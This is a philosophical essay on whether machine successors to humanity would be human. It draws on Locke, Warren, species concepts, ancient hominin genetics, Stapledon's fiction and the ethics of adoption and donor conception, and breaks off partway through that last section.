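# Would intelligent machines that succeed humanity be human?

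## What the question asks and what "human" can mean

Intelligent machines would succeed humanity if they took its place as the most capable beings on Earth, whether or not they descended from us. Engineers and philosophers have argued for decades about what this would mean. Some writers regard machine successors as the next form of humanity, while others think they would be what came after humanity ended.

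Suppose that some centuries from now the species *Homo sapiens* dies out without violence, its last member dying of old age. Machines that people built keep running the ports and power stations, and between them they know everything that humans knew, including every recorded language, Euclid's proofs and how to set a broken leg. Two people today can agree on every detail of this future and still disagree about how to describe it. One says that humanity has survived and changed its bodies, while the other says that humanity is extinct and that some machines have kept its knowledge.

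Neither of them has a fact about the machines wrong. They disagree over the word "human", and they will have trouble settling the matter, because people use that word to answer four separate questions:

- Is the successor a biological human, that is, a member of the species *Homo sapiens*?
- Is it a person? A person here is a being with the mental capacities, such as reason and self-awareness, that many philosophers take to give full moral standing, whatever its species.
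- Is it our descendant? That depends on whether it belongs to a lineage that runs through us, a lineage being a chain of ancestors and descendants in which each produced the next.
- Do we have reason to care about it as one of ours?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that future machines will be human, and the economist Robin Hanson claims that AIs are literally our descendants. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, though the two can sound alike.

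Caring about a being as one of ours is different from granting it moral status. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. A stranger's child has as much moral status as one's own, but parents still put their own child first, and most people think they are right to. Philosophers call this special concern partiality. A machine might therefore have full moral status, so that destroying it would be a grave wrong, yet have no claim to the special concern that people feel for their grandchildren.

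### A Neanderthal, an alien and an embryo

The four answers often differ, as Neanderthals show. Most biologists put Neanderthals in a species of their own, though some count them as a branch of ours. Neanderthals made tools, kept fires and were very probably persons. Many people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so Neanderthals can be our ancestors but not our descendants. A taxonomist could not tell us whether a living Neanderthal would be one of us.

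An intelligent alien is a clearer case, since it shares no ancestor with us. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, imagines a space traveller who lands on an unknown planet, meets creatures unlike any he has seen, and has to decide whether they are people with full moral rights or something he may treat as food. Religion, art and tools would be good evidence that they are people, but their absence would prove little, because people might have outgrown them or never developed them. Warren suggests that he look for consciousness (above all the capacity to feel pain), the ability to solve new and fairly complex problems, activity that neither genes nor outside forces directly control, communication on indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. A being need not have all five to be a person. Consciousness and reasoning alone may well be enough, but a being with none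 of the five is certainly not a person.

A human embryo gets nearly the opposite answers. It belongs to our species and descends from its parents, who may care about it deeply as their own, but it is not a person by Warren's list. Warren was arguing against John Noonan, who defended the Catholic position on abortion. He held that whoever is conceived of human beings is human, and that killing an embryo is therefore wrong. His rule makes descent decide the other questions. Taken literally, it excludes every machine, since people build machines and do not conceive them. Noonan almost certainly did not mean that whatever comes from humans is human, but that looser reading would admit the machines in the ports and power stations.

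Even the human species has no sharp boundary. Turner (2023), in *Will We Know Them When We Meet Them?*, points out that there is no single human genome, only billions of similar ones, and that most of what these genomes have in common is also found in other organisms, chiefly other primates. He cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's view that *Homo sapiens* is a cluster concept, meaning that a creature belongs if it has enough of a set of typical features, and no single list of features is both necessary and sufficient. This vagueness matters for borderline cases, such as an early hominin or a person with many artificial organs, but a machine with no cells and no DNA is clearly outside the species. Anyone who calls such a machine human must mean something other than species membership.

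### Locke's parrot

The English philosopher John Locke distinguished species from personhood in a chapter he added to the second edition of *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694, at William Molyneux's urging (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Locke on Personal Identity*). Locke argued that we must say what kind of thing we mean before we can judge whether it is "the same". He held that "man", "person" and "substance" name three different ideas, and that a thing may stay the same under one of them while changing under another. By "man" he meant what we would now call a human being, as Boeker (2021) notes in *Locke on Persons and Personal Identity*.

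Locke defines a man as an animal, and an animal as a living organised body. A man remains the same man, as an oak remains the same oak, because one life continues while the matter changes. The body must also have a certain form. Locke says that anyone would call a creature of his own shape a man even if it had no more reason than a cat, and would still call a parrot a parrot if he heard it philosophise.

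Locke retells a story about Prince Maurice, who heard of an old parrot that answered questions while he was governing in Brazil, and sent for it. The parrot told him where it came from and said that it looked after chickens. The prince questioned two interpreters separately, and they gave the same account of its words. Locke does not vouch for the story, but he asks what we would say if it were true and all parrots of that kind had always talked this way. He thinks they would pass for "a race of rational animals", but that nobody would consider them men.

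Locke distinguishes a man from a person, which he defines as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection", and that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. He calls "person" a forensic term, meaning that it is used to hold agents accountable. In his example, the soul of a prince, including its memories, enters the body of a cobbler. Locke says everyone can see that the result is the same person as the prince, answerable only for the prince's deeds, though to all his neighbours he is the same man as the cobbler.

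The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* take Locke's story of the parrot as a sign that he was open to persons who are not human. That seems right, although Locke never calls the parrot a person. He defines "person" only in the next section, and the reading comes from comparing that definition with the story.

On these terms, the machines that outlive us could be persons but not men. Locke's distinction between machines and animals is narrower than one might expect, though. He compares an animal's body to a watch, and says that a watch whose parts were constantly repaired and renewed, with one common life, would be very much like an animal. The remaining difference, he says, is that an animal's motion comes from within, while the force that drives a watch comes from outside. A robot that maintained itself and found its own power would make that difference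 hard to maintain.

Locke's argument about the parrot also rests on how people talk. He appeals to "most people's sense" of the word "man", and he grants that everyone is free to attach words to whatever ideas he likes. So the parrot is good evidence that, for English speakers of the 1690s, reason alone did not make something a man. But their usage may not be important, and usage can change.

Locke's account of the person also implies that shared knowledge does not make two beings the same person. He imagines a man now living who has the soul that was once in Nestor, the old king at the siege of Troy. If the man is not conscious of any of Nestor's actions as his own, he is no more the same person as Nestor than anybody else is. Knowing what Nestor did is different from remembering having done it. By that test, machines that had read every diary ever written would be new persons who knew a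 lot about the dead, not continuations of them.

### A description that is also a verdict

When we call a being human, we describe it and usually also say how others must treat it. Warren distinguishes a genetic sense of "human", which covers only members of our species, from a moral sense, in which a human being is a full member of the moral community, with the same rights as everyone else. She shows how an argument can switch between these senses: it is wrong to kill innocent human beings; fetuses are innocent human beings; so it is wrong to kill fetuses. The first premise is self-evident only in the moral sense, and the second is safe to assume only in the genetic sense. The conclusion doesn't follow if the sense changes between premises, and if it stays the same, one of the premises still needs proof.

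Arguments about successors can easily shift between senses of "human" in the same way. One argument is that humanity's survival is what matters, these machines are human, and so nothing that matters is lost if they survive. Most people will agree that humanity's survival matters, but they will be picturing people like themselves. The claim that the machines are human is plausible, at best, in the sense that they are persons. If both premises are about persons, the argument has to assume that the survival of any persons would be enough, which someone who mourns our extinction denies. An argument against the machines can make the same mistake: only humans have rights, machines are not human, so people may do as they like with them. Warren had already rejected this argument in 1973, when she wrote that citizens of the next century should be ready to recognise self-aware robots, if anyone built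 them, as "people in the fullest sense".

Other philosophers have widened the meaning of "human" instead of dividing it into separate senses. Sapontzis (1981) considers Vulcans and other people from science fiction, finds them insignificantly different from earthlings, and concludes that they are human beings "even if not exactly Homo sapiens". Locke, considering a reasoning creature of another species, still called it by its species' name. The two need not disagree about what such a creature is like or can do. However, Sapontzis thinks that in everyday experience a human body is as essential to being a person as reason is, a standard that would include a Vulcan but presumably not a data centre.

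Turner doubts that argument can settle such cases. He says that whether some robots could be persons almost certainly depends on what one means by "person", and he thinks people decide what is human as much by preference and instinct as by reasoning. This is fair about the words but too pessimistic about the separate questions, some of which have plain answers. The machines in the imagined case have no human DNA, and humans built them. If the two people arguing over that case stop using "human" and take the questions one at a time, they will agree on those points and may well agree that the machines are persons. Their remaining disagreement, over whether such an heir is enough, was about value from the start.

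Moral standing may not depend on personhood alone either. Warren's list excludes newborn babies as well as embryos, and in a 1982 postscript she accepts that killing a newborn is not murder on her view, though she gives other reasons why it is nearly always wrong. Many readers will find it very hard to believe that it is not murder. If they are right, one explanation is that a baby's moral standing comes partly from belonging to our species, in which case it would matter morally that the machines do not. Another is that it comes from the baby's capacity to suffer or its future, and a machine could conceivably have those too.

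### What one generation can pass to the next

Disputes about descent are about what one generation must pass on for a later one to continue it. Genetic continuity means that each generation passes its DNA to the next by reproduction. Continuity of knowledge means that people pass on what they learned, such as language, skills, science and customs, through teaching, records or training. Continuity of values means that later generations care about what earlier ones cared about.

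Knowledge and values are distinct, though people tend to conflate them because children usually learn both from their families. A historian can explain why Aztec priests believed that the sun needed human blood without wanting to sacrifice anyone. A father today may also want much the same things for his daughter as a Neolithic farmer wanted for his, while knowing nothing about the farmer. A machine could in principle have an exact account of everything humans ever loved without pursuing any of it.

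With values set aside for the moment, genes and knowledge give four combinations.

| | Knowledge kept | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes kept | Children who grow up with the parents who conceived them, and learn from them | Remote descendants of a few survivors, after a collapse that wiped out all writing, science and present-day languages |
| Genes lost | Machines that hold all human knowledge after the last biological human has died | An intelligent species that evolves from some other mammal long after us and never finds our records |

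Even within our own species, neither gain nor loss is complete from one generation to the next. A child gets about half of its DNA from each parent, and some knowledge is lost. For example, nobody alive can read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete. The cells are therefore best treated as extremes, with intermediate cases between them.

Seven cases will fill in the table: human ancestors, adopted and donor-conceived children, robots that inherit a culture, people who turn into machines, AI systems trained on human writing, proposals to replace humanity, and machines built to outlast it. Most of the machines fall near the corner where knowledge is passed on but genes are not. An adopted child is in a similar position within a single family.

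## Human ancestors: how a lineage changes and is still called human

Our distant ancestors belong near the opposite corner of the table. People alive today inherited their DNA from populations that lived half a million years ago, but almost nothing those populations knew has reached us, except perhaps a few skills such as tending a fire. Most of us would still call at least some of them human.

That willingness lies behind a popular argument about machines. Our ancestors' skulls, brains and habits changed, yet the lineage remained human. According to the argument, an intelligent machine would be a larger change of the same kind. Whether this works depends on how specialists decide which ancestors were human, and on whether their reasons also apply to something people build in a factory.

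### Where specialists draw the line

Palaeoanthropologists classify human fossils mainly by shape. A tall braincase and a chin mark a skull as *Homo sapiens*, and few very old skulls clearly have both. In *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) count only eight African sites with possible early members of our species from roughly 350,000 to 130,000 years ago. Two finds from Ethiopia are the most widely accepted.

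One of the two is Omo I, found in the late 1960s. Vidal and colleagues dated it indirectly. The bones lay beneath a thick bed of volcanic ash, so they must be older than the ash. The ash is too fine to date, but its chemistry matches the deposits of a major eruption of the Shala volcano, some 350 kilometres away. The team dated crystals from those deposits and got a minimum age for Omo I of 233,000 years, give or take 22,000. Earlier work had put its age at about 197,000 years.

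Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco are older still, at about 300,000 years. Max Planck Society's *The first of our kind* presents them as the oldest securely dated remains of our species. Their faces and teeth look modern, but they have long braincases and heavy brows. Science News' *Oldest known Homo sapiens fossils come from northern Africa, studies claim* reports that some scientists suspect these people lived before *Homo sapiens* emerged.

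Several specialists give different dates in Live Science's *When did Homo sapiens first appear?* Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London dates our species from Omo I, because its overall shape is like that of living people. Jean-Jacques Hublin starts with the Moroccan fossils, which he dated, though he stresses that those people differed substantially from us. John Hawks of the University of Wisconsin–Madison relies on genes. He places the origin of our species between a million years ago and about 700,000 years ago, when African populations separated from the ancestors of Neanderthals. His upper figure is about four times Stringer's, though both men know the same fossils. They differ mostly about which event should count as the origin of the species.

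DNA has blurred the line further by showing that Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct people of Asia, had children with our ancestors. According to Live Science's *Scientists discover 2 new 'ghost' lineages that contributed DNA to modern humans*, most living people without sub-Saharan ancestry have about 1% to 2.4% Neanderthal ancestry, and Asians and Oceanians have between 0.1% and 6% Denisovan ancestry. Estimates vary, and *Mapping the gene regulatory landscape of archaic hominin introgression in modern Papuans* gives about 3% Denisovan ancestry for Papuans and under 1% for South and East Asians.

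Some of our ancestors left no known bones. In July 2026 Yulin Zhang, Priya Moorjani and their colleagues compared more than 500 complete genomes of living people and looked for stretches of DNA whose common ancestor lived unusually long ago. They found two previously unidentified populations. One split from our ancestors about 800,000 years ago, and its DNA now makes up 0.5% to 1% of everyone's genome. The other split off about 1.8 million years ago, and its DNA makes up about 0.002% of the genomes of people from Oceania, probably inherited through the Denisovans.

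Some anthropologists count Neanderthals and Denisovans as *Homo sapiens* because both groups interbred with our ancestors. Others classify them as separate species. More DNA is unlikely to settle this dispute, just as more evidence is unlikely to settle the one about the machines running the ports.

In 2018 the palaeontologist Qiang Ji obtained a skull from Harbin, in north-eastern China, from a man who said that his grandfather had dug it up in 1933 and hidden it in a well. The skull is very large and at least 146,000 years old, and in 2021 Ji and his colleagues assigned it to a new species, *Homo longi*. The geneticist Qiaomei Fu then tried and failed to get DNA from a tooth and from the dense bone near the ear. But Fu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *The proteome of the late Middle Pleistocene Harbin individual*, recovered 95 proteins from the bone and found three variants that derive from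 Denisovans.

Only one of those three matches was conclusive, according to Scientific American's *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like*, so Fu then tested a chip of hardened dental plaque. It held mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child and, in this sample, most closely matched that of early Denisovans from Siberia. In *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by using differences in gene regulation to predict what a Denisovan skull should look like and comparing the prediction with disputed fossils. Harbin was among the three closest matches.

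So within four years, scientists had identified a skull once proposed as a new species as the first near-complete skull of a people known since 2010, at first from a finger bone. The molecules show which population the Harbin individual came from, but not whether that population was a separate species or whether we should call it human. Some researchers still use the name *Homo longi* for a lineage that includes the skull.

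Molecules don't always show which population a fossil came from. In 2026 Fu and another team published proteins from six teeth, all perhaps 400,000 years old, from three Chinese sites. They assigned the teeth to *Homo erectus*, an older species, and proposed that it had passed one protein variant to the Denisovans. In *Rethinking Homo erectus and Denisovans with ancient proteins*, Hawks thinks the teeth more likely came from Denisovans. The evidence consists of two changes in a single enamel protein, and he lists four histories that would fit it. He thinks the larger picture is much the same either way, because past people mixed across boundaries that are uncertain.

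### Why there was no first human

Suppose there had been a first human. Her parents must not have met whatever criterion made her human, although she resembled them as closely as daughters usually resemble their parents. She grew up among their kind and learned from them, and if she had children, their father was one of them too. A biologist who put her in a new species would have to classify her and her mother as different species, although species distinctions are meant to separate whole populations.

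The features that define us also appeared separately. At Jebel Irhoud the modern face came before the modern braincase. Eleanor Scerri of the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology told Live Science that different features probably arose at different times in different groups, and combined later as the groups exchanged genes. This fits a 2023 model, based on the genomes of nearly 300 living Africans, in which an ancestral population divided about a million years ago into groups that never entirely stopped interbreeding. Robert Foley of Cambridge described the Africa of the Jebel Irhoud people to Nature Middle East (2017) as "a mosaic of hominin populations". Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

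Some researchers do not accept such a scattered origin. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* reviews the rival hypotheses, which trace our species to one ancestral population in eastern or southern Africa. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (2017) reported that it was unclear whether the modern form emerged rapidly about 200,000 years ago or gradually over the last 400,000. Even a rapid change in one small region would have spread through a population over many generations, so our species would still have had no first member.

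The line of parents and children goes back much further than any of these dates. Hublin and his colleagues have described jaws, teeth and vertebrae from a quarry in Casablanca. The Max Planck Society's *Early hominins from Morocco reveal an African lineage* places these fossils near the common root of *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and Denisovans. The sediment around them records a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, which dates them to 773,000 years ago, give or take 4,000. At 25 years to a generation, about 31,000 generations separate those people from us, and no mother in that line bore a child of a different kind from herself.

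None of this means that there is no real difference between human and non-human. Children and adults are different, even though there is no particular day on which a child becomes an adult.

### What a species is

Philosophers and biologists have offered at least three accounts of what the boundary between human and non-human marks. Two imagined cases help show how these accounts differ. The first is a creature that evolved on a distant planet and, by coincidence, matches a human being cell for cell and gene for gene, but shares no ancestor with us. The second is an intelligent machine that people built on Earth but that is unlike us.

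According to the oldest account, a species is a class whose members share an essence, a set of properties that every member has and that together are enough for membership. Gold is such a class, since any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever and however it formed. If the human essence lies in our genome and anatomy, the alien duplicate is human and the machine is not. If it lies in reason or language, the machine and Locke's parrot may also be human.

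This account counts machines as human most readily, but it fits biology badly. Members of a species vary, and their descendants may lose a feature that all members share today without immediately leaving the species. The cluster view, which Turner reports from Birnbacher, is a less strict version that easily counts the duplicate as human. A machine with language and humour but no body might have some of the typical features, and people would then argue about how many are enough.

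Another definition, which the biologist Ernst Mayr made standard in the twentieth century, is that a species is a group of populations whose members do or could interbreed, and which do not interbreed with other groups. The duplicate could presumably have children with one of us if it ever got here, so on a generous reading of "could" it belongs to our species. On a strict reading it does not, because its population has never exchanged genes with ours. The machine fails on both readings. The test is also hard to apply across time. Nobody can find out whether Omo I could have had children with a person born in 1990, and this lack of evidence is partly why palaeoanthropologists turned to anatomical features such as the chin.

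In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), Michael Ghiselin made the more radical argument that a species is an individual. He meant that it is one particular thing with a beginning, a place and an end, like the Roman Empire, not that it is an organism. Hull developed the idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), arguing that species can only play their part in evolution if they are historical entities localised in space and time. Natural selection works by inheritance, so what evolves must be a chain of reproducing organisms, and creatures on another planet cannot be part of that chain however much they resemble the ones here.

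On this account, organisms are parts of their species roughly as cells are parts of a body, and "*Homo sapiens*" works like a proper name. An exact copy of the Roman Empire in another galaxy would not be the Roman Empire. Likewise, an alien duplicate of a human is not a member of *Homo sapiens*.

On the historical account, likeness does not decide membership in a species, so machines could not be excluded merely for being too different from us. Some biologists even say that a lineage remains one species through any amount of change until it splits. But a machine would still have to be part of the human lineage, and organisms become part of a lineage when its existing members reproduce. Things that members build, such as a beaver's dam, do not become part of it. Anyone who uses this account to argue that machines would be human must show that building them is more like having a child than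 like a beaver building a dam.

The historical account seems to me the best of the three as biology, but it implies that the duplicate isn't human, which is a good reason not to base morality on it. If the duplicate came to Earth, it could fall in love, stand for parliament and grieve for its mother. Nobody would think it permissible to mistreat it because its great-grandparents came from another planet.

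### The argument from change

With these accounts in hand, we can write the argument out:

1. Our lineage has changed greatly in body and mind, and it stayed human throughout.
2. It stayed human because each generation differed only slightly from the one before.
3. Intelligent machines would be a further stage of the same lineage, and small steps would lead to them.
4. Therefore those machines would be human.

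Premise 1 is true only of a stretch of the lineage that we chose. Our ancestors 300,000 years ago had heavy brows, those several million years ago were apes, and those a few hundred million years before that were fish. If we start the lineage at the point where we become willing to call its members "human", it has been human throughout by definition, which is little evidence about what happens next.

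The earlier part of the same history also refutes premise 2. Our ancestors of ten million years ago were not human, and each generation since has differed only slightly from the one before. If small steps could never add up to a change in what kind of creature a lineage is, we would not be human either. Since we are human, a long enough series of small steps can change a lineage's kind, so our descendants can stop being human in the same way.

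Birds descend from fish through an unbroken series of parents and young, in which every hatchling belonged to the same species as its parents. Some ancient fish are therefore ancestors of sparrows, because an ancestor of an ancestor is also an ancestor, however long the series. But similarity can be lost along the way, because each creature can differ slightly from the next until the first and last have almost nothing in common, as in a row of paint samples that runs from red to yellow.

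A good reply to the case of the birds is that many biologists now name groups by descent alone, so that a group includes an ancestor and all its descendants. By that convention, birds are dinosaurs and, strictly speaking, bony fish as well. Someone could likewise use "human" for the first people and all their descendants, whatever those turn out to be like. This is consistent, but calling the machines human would then imply nothing about what they were like, whether they had minds, or whether we should be glad of them. Even a blind cave-dwelling grub would be human if it descended from us. The defender's whole case would also rest on premise 3, because the machines would have to be our descendants.

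Manufacture makes a difference here. The fossil and genetic record contains enormous changes, but every one of them passed from parent to offspring through living cells. Even Neanderthals and the unknown people whom Zhang and Moorjani's team detected contributed to our genome by having children with our ancestors. The 773,000 years of change in skull shape show that reproduction can produce very different bodies, but they are not evidence of what happens when reproduction stops.

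Engineers could conceivably fill in the gap. Parents might edit their children's genes, then grow the children in artificial wombs, then add electronic parts before birth, until after many generations no cells remained. (Replacing one person's parts over a lifetime is a different case, since it concerns whether an individual survives.) Such a series would considerably weaken the objection to premise 3 if it happened. But a company that designs a machine, assembles it and switches it on has not taken those steps, so the objection still applies to its machine, even if such a series could have produced it.

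It is also unclear how to measure the size of a step in a lineage. Even a crude robot is physically less like its makers than a Neanderthal was like us, but a machine might converse more like us than an early hominin who had no language. People who care mostly about minds will call the change small, and people who care about bodies and births will call it vast, so each side reaches its conclusion by choosing what to measure.

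I think the record still supports a more modest argument, that a being's unfamiliar form cannot by itself show that it falls outside humanity. Our lineage has already taken in people with different skulls and at least four populations that had been separate for hundreds of thousands of years. This is strong evidence against the claim, sometimes made by critics, that machines could not be human, or could not be our heirs, simply because they would be so unlike us. The argument removes that objection but gives no positive reason to include machines.

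### How one ancestor's genes thin out

A defender of premise 3 might answer that the break in reproduction matters less than it seems, because most of our distant ancestors left us no DNA. The claim about DNA is true, and the population geneticist Graham Coop explains why with a short calculation in *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013).

You received 22 chromosomes from your mother, leaving aside the sex chromosomes. Each is a patchwork of the copies that she had from her own two parents, because paired chromosomes swap stretches when an egg or a sperm forms. Across the whole set there are about 33 swaps per generation. Your mother's DNA therefore came to you in 22 pieces, which break into about 55 blocks when we trace them to her parents and about 88 when we trace them to her grandparents. If your parents are generation 1, the number of blocks on your mother's side that trace to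 generation k is about

22 + 33(k − 1).

The number of ancestors on that side doubles with each generation back, so k generations back it is 2^(k−1). The ancestors soon outnumber the blocks, which increase only by addition.

Agranat-Tamir, Mooney and Rosenberg (2024), in *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations*, derive the figure of 33 from the length of the genome, about 3,300 million DNA letters, and an average of one swap per 100 million letters. The total rises by the same amount in each generation because the pieces you inherit through your mother always add up to one set of chromosomes, however many ancestors they came from.

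Dividing the number of blocks by the number of ancestors gives the average number of blocks from each ancestor. Coop then assumes that each block comes from a random ancestor, independently of the others, so the number from each ancestor roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the chance of getting no blocks from a particular ancestor is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718.

Ten generations back, there are 22 + 33 × 9 = 319 blocks and 2^9 = 512 ancestors on that side. That is an average of 319/512, or about 0.62 blocks per ancestor, and e^(−0.62) is about 0.54. So there is a 54% chance that a given ancestor left you none of these blocks. The same calculation gives the following results for other generations.

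| Generations back | Ancestors on one side | Blocks on that side | Average per ancestor | Chance of no DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 154 | 9.6 | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 128 | 253 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 10 | 512 | 319 | 0.62 | 54% |
| 16 | 32,768 | 517 | 0.016 | 98% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 649 | 0.0012 | 99.9% |

The approximation gives a tiny chance that a parent left you no DNA, so Agranat-Tamir and colleagues set that chance to zero by hand. It ignores the sex chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA, so it misses the mitochondrial DNA you inherited through your unbroken female line. It also assumes that no ancestor appears twice in the family tree, which is false far enough back. Within those limits it works well, and Coop found that it matched simulations based on real recombination data.

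Peter Donnelly made this point in 1983, using two writers as examples. Someone who descends from Robert Burns, born in 1759, probably carries some of his genes, while someone who descends from William Shakespeare, born in 1564, by a single line probably carries none. Agranat-Tamir and colleagues calculated the chances for a descendant born in 1960, assuming 25 years per generation. Burns is eight generations back, and the chance that the descendant carries some of his DNA is 86%. For Shakespeare, who is sixteen generations back, the chance is under 2%.

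The calculation is relevant to machines because it shows that you can be someone's descendant without having any of their DNA. Ten generations back, your family tree has 1,024 places, and by Coop's formula only about 475 of the people in them gave you any DNA. The rest are still your ancestors, because you would not have been born without them. If a proud descendant of Shakespeare learned that she had none of his DNA, she would have no reason to stop being proud of descending from him.

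All of your DNA came from people ten generations back, 475 of your 1,024 ancestors in that generation, so genetic continuity does not fade even though the contribution of any one ancestor shrinks. Someone who inherited no block of DNA from Shakespeare still has a genome nearly identical to his, as any two people do. A machine, by contrast, has no DNA from any of those 1,024 people or from anyone since.

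So the defender's reply only partly succeeds. It shows that someone can descend from a person whose DNA they don't carry. But that is because a chain of births connects the two, and each of those births did pass on DNA. Without the births, something else would have to connect them.

### Stapledon's eighteen species

The English writer Olaf Stapledon took the argument from change to an extreme in his novel *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows humanity through eighteen species over some two billion years. He calls our species the First Men, the next the Second Men, and so on. A catastrophe that we cause leaves a few dozen survivors in the Arctic. Millions of years later, their descendants evolve into the Second Men, who are larger and kinder than we are.

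Later species are deliberate creations. The Third Men, who love shaping living things, manipulate human germ cells to grow the Fourth Men, enormous brains that live in buildings and have almost no bodies. The Fourth Men eventually see what they lack and design the Fifth Men, who have bodies again. Much later, the Eighth Men have to leave Venus for Neptune, and design a dwarf species to live in its crushing gravity. That species' civilisation collapses, and its descendants spread over the planet as beasts, without speech or any memory of what they were. After a very long time, intelligence returns in one of these animal stocks, and Stapledon resumes his count with the Tenth Men.

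Neither a common form nor shared knowledge can be the reason for calling all of these human. The Great Brains have almost nothing in common physically with a flying species that lives on Venus, and the Tenth Men inherit no knowledge. The Tenth Men belong in the cell of the earlier table where genes survive and knowledge does not, although few of the original genes can be left after so long on Neptune and so much design.

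The way Stapledon numbers the human species in the novel comes closest to a rule with two conditions, that a species is human if it descends from the First Men and has a mind of roughly the human kind or better. He gives no number to the intelligent Martians, who invade the Earth as clouds of tiny particles, or to the intelligent natives of Venus, whom the Fifth Men exterminate to make room for themselves, and neither species descends from the First Men. He also leaves out the beasts of Neptune, which descend from us as surely as the Tenth Men do but don't have minds of that kind.

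The double rule is reasonable, and it explains why readers accept the Great Brains as a monstrous form of humanity more easily than they accept the Martians. Stapledon's designers work on living material that came from earlier humans, so the line of descent still includes something like birth. A thinking machine would satisfy the half of the rule about minds. The novel has many artificial people in it, but it gives less support than one might expect for the idea that a machine would satisfy the other half.

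At the end, even Stapledon's narrator, one of the Eighteenth Men, stops using descent to decide what is human. The Sun is about to destroy his species, and they set out to scatter artificial seeds of life among the stars. At most, the seeds can become simple organisms with a built-in bias towards evolving the essentials of human nature, yet the narrator calls them the seeds of a new humanity. He has gone back to the idea of an essence, and hopes that something with the right qualities will be human wherever it comes from.

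## Adopted and donor-conceived children: what a genetic tie adds

Upbringing might connect a successor to us even if births do not. An adopted daughter gets her language, her table manners and perhaps her politics from parents who gave her no DNA, and almost everyone counts her as their child. Donor conception separates genes from upbringing less completely, because a child conceived with a donated egg or donated sperm usually grows up with one genetic parent and one non-genetic parent. If people in these families lose something important because they lack a genetic tie, genetic continuity probably matters morally, and it is harder to regard machines as our heirs.

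### Velleman's mirror

The philosopher David Velleman thinks they do lose something. *Family History* (Velleman 2005) begins with his great-grandparents Nathan and Golda, who left Ukraine for London and later New York. Golda signed her children's birth certificates with an x, and three generations later Velleman writes essays for a living. He believes he inherited the couple's restlessness, but he can't tell whether it reached him through genes or through how his grandfather raised his mother and how she raised him. He grants that his own children would have picked up attitudes from whoever reared the people who reared them, related or not. He asks whether their biological ancestors would still have mattered to them if other people had passed down those attitudes.

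Velleman's answer depends on how people come to know themselves. People cannot put into words much of what they know about their own character, though they would immediately recognise someone with the same manner and temper. Introspection is a poor way to get this knowledge, and so is a mirror, because people pose in front of it. Velleman quotes the art historian Bernard Berenson, who was climbing a staircase towards a tall mirror when he saw a man he didn't much care for, and only then recognised himself. Velleman argues that parents and siblings offer that unposed view every day, and also show what a person of that temperament can make of a life. He writes that people who know no biological relatives must be "permanently self-blind". A file listing a donor's height and hobbies is no substitute, since this kind of likeness has to be seen.

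Velleman concludes that anonymous egg and sperm donation is wrong but adoption is not. Adoptive parents step in for a child who already needs a family, whereas people who use an anonymous donor create a child intending that it will never know one of its biological parents.

Velleman's evidence for the central premise is thin. The academic blog Crooked Timber questioned it in *David Velleman on Family History* (2006), pointing out that one of his two main reasons is the story of his own family. That story also fits the argument badly, because Nathan and Golda died long before Velleman was born, so he is not acquainted with them, and he admits that what he says about inheriting their qualities is speculation.

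### Haslanger and the linen shirt

Haslanger (2009), in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, notices the same gap. She is a philosopher and the adoptive mother of two children. She and her husband have worked to stay close to both birth families, but she denies that a good life requires such contact. Adopted people can build a story about their origins from a few known facts, as Velleman did, and they can see themselves in friends, adoptive relatives and characters in novels.

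She also argues that people could not recognise a relative as similar to them without already knowing something about themselves. Velleman can answer that other people often point out the likeness first. Her doubts about which likenesses people notice are harder to answer. Because Haslanger is white and her son Isaac is Black, nobody had told her that he looked like her until a friend did. The friend constantly heard that her own sons looked like her, but could not see it. If people find resemblance where they expect kinship, some of the likeness Velleman sees between relatives may come from that expectation.

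Haslanger borrows an example from Adam Smith for her main argument. Smith supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in the Europe of his day a labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Custom had made the shirt a necessity, so a man who lacked one really was worse off. Haslanger thinks that knowing one's biological relatives is a necessity of this sort. Western culture treats a couple who marry and raise the children they conceive as the pattern for every family, and people who don't know which relatives they resemble suffer for not fitting it. She would rather society weaken this pattern, so that people no longer need the answers so badly, than help them by giving everyone the answers.

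The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether the need would survive a change of culture. Velleman, in a later paper that Haslanger quotes, says that virtually every society has reared children among their kin. Haslanger replies with John Stuart Mill's point that the subjection of women was also universal, which did not make it good. She adds that babies used to need breast milk and the nearest source was usually the mother, which would explain the custom without appealing to self-knowledge. This fairly rebuts the argument from custom, but it does not show that the need is only a custom, since a universal desire, such as the desire for friends, can reflect more than local culture.

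Comparisons among adopted people would be better evidence. According to research that Haslanger cites, those whose families place great importance on biological parenthood are more likely to struggle with their identity and to search for their birth relatives. Her theory predicts this, but a teenager's struggles might also lead a family to dwell on biology. Velleman cites an estimate that about half of adopted people search at some point, which is consistent with either view. In one study of adopted adults, those who searched had lower self-esteem and more symptoms of depression than those who did not, but it is unclear whether these problems came before the search.

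### Families followed for twenty years

Adopted children have more psychological problems on average than other children, but the difference is small and comes mostly from a minority with severe difficulties. This difference can't show how much a missing genetic tie matters, because many adopted children were also exposed to drugs before birth, or to neglect and repeated changes of carer before their adoption. Donor-conceived children rarely face such hardships, so comparing them with other children gives a clearer measure of the tie's effect.

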